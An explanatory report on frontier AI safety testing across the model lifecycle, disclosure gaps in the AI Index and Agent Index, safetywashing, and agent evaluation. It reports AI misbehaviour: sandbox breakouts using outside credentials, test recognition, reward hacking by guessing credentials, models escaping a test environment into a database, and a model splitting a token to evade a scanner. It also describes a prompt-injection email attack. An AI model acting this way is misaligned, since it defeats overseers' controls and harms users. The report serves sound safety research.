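# Safety testing across the life of a frontier AI model, and its lag behind capability testing

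## Kinds of safety test and the stages of a model's life

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Safety tests are experiments to find out whether a model could do serious harm, either because someone misuses it (for example, to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon) or because it takes damaging actions nobody asked for. The companies that build the models run many of these tests, and government institutes and independent evaluators run others.

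Developers have to experiment to find out what a model can do, because it learns its abilities in training. As the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, training adjusts a network's numerical weights over billions or trillions of examples, and the network picks up patterns that no engineer coded by hand. Researchers sometimes discover what a model has learned only after its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that would explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code. How useful a test result is depends on what the test measures and when in the model's life it takes place.

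### What a test can measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, when testers help it perform at its best. For example, Anthropic checks how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models can rediscover. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

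A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For the same release, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching real systems. It then ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios inside the sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. The model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

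A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and account controls hold up against people seeking harmful help. Before the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's testers and outside bug hunters attacked the filters that screen requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports the company's finding that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

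A good result on one of these measures is a poor guide to the others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the bug-finding results of Mythos 5.1. Between the same two versions, the rate of sandbox-breaking fell from 21% to 3.1%, so capability rose while a dangerous propensity fell. Safeguards can also differ even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic sells one model as Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers and as Fable 5.2 to everyone, and the Fable version blocks the writing of attack code.

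Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, reports that refusals lowered some of its scores when it was tested for help with biological weapons, so testers used a "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of a different model, Claude Opus 5, on running an online influence campaign. That version fell well short of the skill needed, and the finished model refused the task. The refusal alone would not have shown testers what the model might do if someone jailbroke it.

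Propensity is the hardest of the three measures to trust because it depends on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues this for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. When an agent's surroundings keep changing, results from past data become outdated, and evaluators have to rely on what the agent is capable of. A model may also recognise a test. Both 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found internal activity that largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The 3.1% figure may therefore partly reflect good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

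Measurement of propensity is also less mature. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that evaluation has mostly concentrated on capabilities, and that propensity is usually measured as a simple average of some bias or tendency. The paper's experiments covered traits such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Among systems of similar ability, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in task performance.

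### Benchmarks and red teaming

Testers can make any of these measurements with benchmarks or red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can repeat it and compare models. It is quick and inexpensive to run, but it no longer separates models once most of them score near the top, and a model that saw the questions in training will get an inflated score. In red teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately attack a model to find failures before someone else does. Red-teamers adapt to what they find, which a fixed set of tasks doesn't allow. However, the results depend heavily on who attacks, for how long and with what access, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not prove that the risk is low.

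Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, show how widely results can vary for the same model. On a benchmark of such attacks, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 tries. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts across 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios. Both attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which made the conditions harsh, and an extra layer of detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate to 12.80%.

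### From pretraining to retirement

In October 2023, days before hosting the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a set of possible safety practices for frontier developers. The document was informational, not binding, but it recommended evaluation and red teaming at several checkpoints, with a decision tied to each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, images or audio for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before this starts, developers can test earlier or smaller models to estimate how dangerous abilities grow with size. During pretraining, they can track progress roughly with quick benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier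 Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes these measures as leading indicators. Developers can learn little from them about how the finished product will behave, but a sudden jump can justify fuller tests, tighter security for the rest of the run, or a pause.

Developers then train the raw model further to make it useful. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system is meant to reward the results the developer wants. During this stage, a developer can watch tendencies form and sometimes discover that it has been rewarding the wrong thing. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer-use exercises were rewarding the model for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating had spread to exercises outside the training set. The company audited every exercise in that group and removed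 the faulty ones from later runs. A test at launch might have caught this behavior, but it would have been a poor way to find the cause.

The developer's own staff then start to use the model, often well before the public can. Testers can observe it doing real work for the first time, with real tools and access to company systems, and the developer has to decide whether to widen, restrict or suspend that access. The model can already cause harm at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models that ordinary customers could not use got out of a test environment and broke into another company's database. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* cites the episode as evidence that the danger starts long before release.

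Before release, the near-final version gets the widest set of tests, covering capability, propensity and safeguards. Besides releasing the model fully or withholding it, a developer can limit access to vetted users, add filters, or keep the model on its own servers, where the developer can still change the model. Publishing the weights for anyone to download rules out most of those options, because nobody can recall the weights and users may remove the safeguards.

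Developers continue to fine-tune a model and connect it to new tools after release, and each change can invalidate earlier test results. The UK government advised re-evaluating models at regular intervals, and especially after a major update, with the option of changing safeguards, temporarily limiting access or rolling the model back.

A retired model may still need safety testing, because a newer product can use it. When Fable 5.1's safety filter blocks a cyber request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by Gray Swan's stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had sent requests to the weaker model, and a developer that tested only its newest model would have missed this.

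### Thresholds

A test result changes a decision only if someone has settled beforehand what should follow from it. This is the purpose of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A company first works out with specialists how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It then names the ability that would matter, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, and tests for it. If the model has the ability, the company adds the safeguards it has promised or stops. The British paper also recommended lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a model whose abilities jump between two tests does not cross the main threshold without being noticed.

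*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea of such policies, dates the first company policy to September 2023, a month before the British paper. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine addressed when or how often to test.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyberattack for a coming model, Astra, and it tightened security without waiting for certainty. Further tests showed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company delayed parts of its development and release,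 as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes.

Applying a threshold can involve more judgment than the term suggests. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed its first biological threshold, and it treats recent models as if they had. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a great deal of data on its second biological threshold and then decides by feel, without saying what score would have triggered it. He agreed with that particular decision. Still, outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold when it hasn't said what result would trigger it.

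### One checkpoint or many

Developers can combine these pieces in two ways. With a final checkpoint, a developer runs one battery of tests shortly before launch and uses the results to decide whether to release the model. With a lifecycle practice, the developer repeats tests from training onwards, decides in advance which results will trigger stronger measures, requires a review before the model moves to the next stage, and turns failures found through monitoring into new tests.

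There is a reasonable case for testing at a checkpoint before release, because it examines the model that people will use, whereas testing a half-trained model may reveal very little. The Frontier Model Forum adds that misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so tests for it can wait until close to release. For a model only slightly better than one already judged safe, a few days of automated benchmarks are often enough. Tests of the specific skills that experts regard as obstacles to an attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations, in which novices attempt the steps of an attack with and without the model, cost so much that running them on every model may not be feasible.

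All of this assumes that harm begins at launch. The Forum itself lists exceptions: models that act on their own, deceive their testers, or would be so useful to a sophisticated adversary that theft of the weights would be dangerous. Those risks exist as soon as the model does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a related objection from safety engineering. Aircraft-engine makers test what happens when a bird hits the engine, but that test is one step in an argument that covers all of design and development. On this view, a model's good behaviour in a test just before release cannot replace evidence that its makers took care throughout.

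The most direct evidence that models need repeated testing is a failure reported in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, staff saw behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them at run time, stating in its reasoning that the aim was to get round the scanner. Each step could look harmless by itself. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and replayed some of the old situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is OpenAI's own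 account, and a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, but a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own pre-deployment tests.

Lifecycle testing takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for deployment, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements, which include safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), slow its releases, so a competitor that skips them can release sooner. The pre-release checkpoint is under the same pressure, perhaps more,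 because it comes close to the launch date. In April 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

Practice in 2026 lies between the two designs. Developers' own testing has spread into training and internal use, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that external evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment and from the outside. Written commitments can also lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework zero for the frequency of its evaluations. The framework promised to repeat them, typically as a model "nears or completes training", but set no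 interval in time or computing power.

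## What developers report: the 2026 AI Index

Outsiders learn about most of a developer's tests from what the developer publishes when it releases a model. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks these publications in its AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the latest edition, includes two tables on the same seven models, most of which came out in late 2025. One table shows which of nine capability benchmarks each model's developer reported. The other does the same for nine responsible-AI benchmarks, the Index's term for tests of safety, security, fairness, factuality and human agency.

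### The two tables

Most of the capability benchmarks are exams. MMLU, which the table groups with two variants, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields. MMMU has college-level questions about images. AIME 2025 comes from an American high-school mathematics contest, while FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some at research level. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles. The other two benchmarks more closely resemble real work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in existing software, and in τ²-bench it must handle customer-service conversations using software tools.

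The responsible-AI benchmarks are more varied. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model complies with harmful requests, including ones that use a jailbreak. Toxic WildChat uses toxic messages from real chatbot conversations, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and WMDP tests knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out a cyberattack. MakeMePay tests whether a model can persuade another model to hand over money, and MakeMeSay tests whether it can trick another model into saying a secret word.

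The filled cells add up as follows.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57% of the cells in the capability table and 8% of those in the responsible-AI table. Four of the seven models had no responsible-AI results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a StrongREJECT result.

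Some of these companies publish few scores of any kind. The capability table has three entries each for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large, and none for Grok 4.1. But a general reluctance to publish can't explain the gap at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which together filled 24 of their 27 cells in the capability table and 4 of 27 in the responsible-AI table.

### What an empty cell means

An empty cell means that the developer published no score on that benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer neglected the subject. Stanford HAI itself notes that the companies run internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment tests but rarely disclose the results using a common set of benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and its bug hunters' attacks on the Fable filters would not fill any cells.

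Outsiders can compare seven models by their GPQA scores, but they can't tell from Anthropic's sandbox results whether a rival's model would have done better.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the count. Stanford HAI gives dates for seven of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks, ranging from 2021 (BBQ) to 2024. A developer may have good reason to drop a test that has become too easy for its models, but the table would show this as a missing result. However, capability benchmarks age too, and developers have agreed on replacements for those. AIME supplies new problems every year, and ARC-AGI-2 replaced an earlier set of puzzles. Developers have not renewed a shared set of safety tests in the same way.

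Filled cells can also be hard to interpret. A high score on Cybench means a model is good at hacking, and a high score on WMDP means it knows more about weapons. The two persuasion games measure a skill useful for fraud. All four evaluations measure capability, so even a full set of results would show almost nothing about a model's behaviour or its safeguards.

Fairness is also hard to score because it depends heavily on context. Stanford HAI points out that a measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit a medical one, so no single score can settle whether a model is fair. Developers could reasonably cite this for leaving out BBQ, but it hardly excuses leaving out StrongREJECT, since refusals and resistance to jailbreaks mean roughly the same thing for every chatbot.

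Outside testers could fill the gaps, but the best-known comparison sites, such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena, concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and images. One exception is factuality, which Artificial Analysis tests by asking each model 6,000 questions and deducting points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Hallucination rates for the 26 models in Stanford HAI's chart ranged from 22%, for a test version of Grok 4.20, to 94%. Grok 4.1, an earlier model in the same family, has no entry in either table. Factuality is only one aspect of safety, but this result is a reason not to treat a company's unreported results as a sign of a bad model.

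### Wider studies of disclosure

Seven models and eighteen benchmarks are a small sample. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is broader in scope and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and its tests, and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI cites the fall as evidence that AI companies became less transparent.

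The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on its own practices, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Scores rose in 2024 because companies could earn points for disclosing previously unpublished information in their submissions, and each did so on an average of 16.6 indicators.

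Some of the decline is probably real. Mistral lost 37 points between the two editions, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six or fewer. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that does not depend on how the indicators are worded.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but they explained little about their methods and gave outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

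Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined seven subjects more closely: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They graded 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Each got 0 on a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague statement, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties' reporting.

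Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers by subject, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it had results on bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out.

Comparing a single company's reports over time avoids this problem, and shows a decline. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early OPT and Llama models but only vague statements for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines, and reporting of environmental impacts across the industry dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023. But the decline has not been steady. Reports on models from the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28 across the seven subjects, and the average rose to 0.66 the next quarter, although that quarter had only 11 models.

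The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. The interviews suggest that some of the gaps exist because developers give those topics low priority. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Interviewees also blamed a lack of good methods for the gaps on privacy and labour conditions. A lack of methods doesn't explain the gap on environmental costs, because several companies used to report them.

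These findings concern social harms. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those evaluations deal with dangers such as biological weapons. Developers may therefore have been testing more for catastrophic risks while reporting less about bias.

### What the questions cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) studies coverage by classifying the test questions themselves. Its categories come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The 194,955 questions come from six well-known benchmarks: MMLU, BBQ, Humanity's Last Exam, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed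 closely with the experts on that sample and then labelled the full set. A question could count towards several categories.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. Across the collection, only 31 questions were about offensive hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 about autonomy. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

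Even the large numbers overstate the coverage. MMLU supplied more than 88,000 of the hallucination questions, which counted only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, a standard that doesn't distinguish ignorance from fabrication.

The zeros also need a caveat, because none of the six benchmarks is a dedicated test of dangerous capability. A common-sense quiz, for example, is not expected to measure self-replication. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but those tests are not among the six. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the public benchmarks most companies have in common provide very little evidence about the gravest risks. Prandi and colleagues similarly write that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own" as evidence that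 a developer has met the EU's requirements.

Tests for those risks exist elsewhere. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, how much of the property it covered, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study rated highly on the last point. The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the studies' quality rather than an estimate of probability. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, well behind those now in use.

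### Whether anyone can check the scores

A published score is of limited use to someone who can't repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked each for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These include the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every agent benchmark result lacked a description of the test plan and its limits.

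A rate of 100% suggests that some of this information may have been lost when the team collected results from leaderboards and other databases. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting itself. They also made a fairer comparison, using 180 model-benchmark pairs with results reported by both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

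Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The collection also confirms the pattern in the AI Index tables. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, where most scores came from someone other than the model's developer.

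### The safetywashing argument

Even if developers filled every cell, the meaning of a good score would be unclear. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A company could then train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice the paper called safetywashing.

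To test the idea, they needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and several tests of mathematics and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. Principal component analysis then gave them a weight for each benchmark, chosen so that the weighted sum separates the models as much as possible. If *b*₁ to *b*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then

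capability score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

They then ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. With *n* models and no ties, it is

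ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones give about 0, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

Their results varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
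|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Reading correctly despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Not guessing from a stereotype | −37.3% |
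| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues analysed GPQA, for example, as a safety benchmark because its creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But the AI Index now lists it in its capability table.

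A tick in a table can mislead, as with BBQ. For half of the benchmark's questions, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, which tests whether the model guesses from a stereotype. The other half adds the missing information, so a model can do well by reading carefully. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from this easier half as a measure of safety.

More capable models tended to do worse on the jailbreak, sycophancy and weapons tests, so a company can't improve those scores just by training a bigger model.

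### Replies and later findings

One reply is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves automatically with capability. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but they argue that a company shouldn't present such gains as the product of safety work, and that researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

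A second objection is that correlation doesn't establish the cause. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues partly answered this by repeating the analysis on base models, which have only been pretrained. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, so differences in safety training are unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for that benchmark.

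The results also depend on which models and scoring rule a researcher uses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. Models' scores on safe and unsafe records together had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The correlation was only 0.16 when the researchers counted just how often a model correctly cleared a safe record, though it had been 0.85 on that measure when they had tested only nine models. A more basic flaw in the benchmark's official score is that a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested.

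Tests of propensity seem less prone to safetywashing. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. This fits Ren and colleagues' results on sycophancy and suggests developers can't rely on capability gains to make models behave well.

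Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader check with 53 models, 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Agreement among safety benchmarks was often weak, and in some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Weak agreement means that a model can lead on one bias test and trail on another, so a company can choose to publish the more flattering result. It does not prove that any one benchmark is bad, because a word like "bias" covers several different problems.

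The capability benchmarks, by contrast, overlapped too much. Scores on a "reasoning" test agreed about as well with scores on "knowledge" tests as with scores on other "reasoning" tests. The AI Index's capability table, the fuller of its two, may therefore contain less information than its 36 ticks suggest.

Researchers disagree less about how to improve safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues want the correlation with capability to be measured and reported for every new safety benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends borrowing from established risk management, including expressing scores as probabilities and stating clearly what a benchmark cannot measure.

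### Models released since the tables

Developers have released several generations of models since the Index compiled its tables, and some developers now publish far more about safety. Anthropic's sandbox results and OpenAI's account of failures its pre-release tests missed reveal more than a BBQ score would. But most of the numbers still come from tests that each company designed itself.

Companies that use a shared benchmark have not always chosen a good one. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report only one bias benchmark, the accuracy score from BBQ. In their data, that score followed models' rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies were still using BBQ in a way that rewards capability two years after Ren and colleagues warned about it.

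Disclosure is thinner for many models whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documents that accompany such models and found that their safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, any failure the developer observed, or the conditions under which the safeguards fail. The use of safety-related terms depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta and Google used them more often than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Counting words is a crude measure of testing, but the lack of test descriptions matters because people who download these models have to decide for themselves which safeguards to add.

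## Safety testing of agents: the 2025 AI Agent Index

Model cards and system cards mostly describe a model by itself, but people increasingly use models as part of agents. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, often called a harness, which supplies instructions, tools, memory and permission to act. Two agents that run on the same model can carry very different risks, so testing the model covers only part of the product.

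### What a test of the model misses

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant that manages their email to check for anything urgent. The inbox contains a reminder about a contract deadline and an attacker's message that looks like a marketing email. The message hides an instruction to mark the reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

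A question-and-answer test would not reveal this failure, because the user's request is harmless and the reply looks harmless. The damage happens in between, when the assistant uses a tool to change the mailbox. The hostile text also comes from a third party, so a tester who only types questions would never show it to the model.

The amount of damage depends on the assistant's permissions. One that can only read email would leave the reminder marked as unread, and the user might still notice it. An attacker could do far more with one that can send messages or pay invoices. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, it might also store the hidden instruction and follow it again later.

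Agents can also fail without an attacker. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes a model that used a search tool that returns at most five calendar events, received five, and assumed there were no others. An email assistant that made the same mistake could miss an urgent message. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an assistant handles each email correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance of handling 100 emails without a mistake.

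*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training suits chatbots because the harm is in the text they produce. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Deleting an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it deleted, which can't be determined from the action itself. The paper concludes that developers can't train this kind of safety into a model, and that other software must check each action against what the user has authorised. This conclusion is probably too strong, since newer models resist hidden instructions better than older ones. But the argument explains why a model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of an agent's behaviour.

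Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 alone failed on 2% of the requests. It failed on 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent, and on 20% and 24% inside two others. A fourth harness, STELLA, made no difference to its failure rate.

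The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Luna, did no worse on plain requests inside any of the harnesses than on its own. But when an automated attacker adapted its requests to the model's replies, the model failed 2% of the time on its own and between 8% and 30% of the time inside the harnesses. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of a harness cause the change. They also relied on GPT-5.5 to judge whether answers were harmful, so some of the chemistry it judged harmful may not work. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers need to test each combination of model and harness.

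### How the Index chose and coded 30 agents

Few developers publish tests of that kind. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026), which covers products available at the end of 2025. The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and then applied three sets of criteria.

To be included in the index, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, change things in the outside world and handle vague instructions. It also needed some sign of real influence, such as at least 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code; 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 platforms for automating business tasks,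 such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering areas such as its design, autonomy and safety testing. Each researcher handled particular fields across all 30 agents, and at least one colleague checked each entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

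| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 8 |

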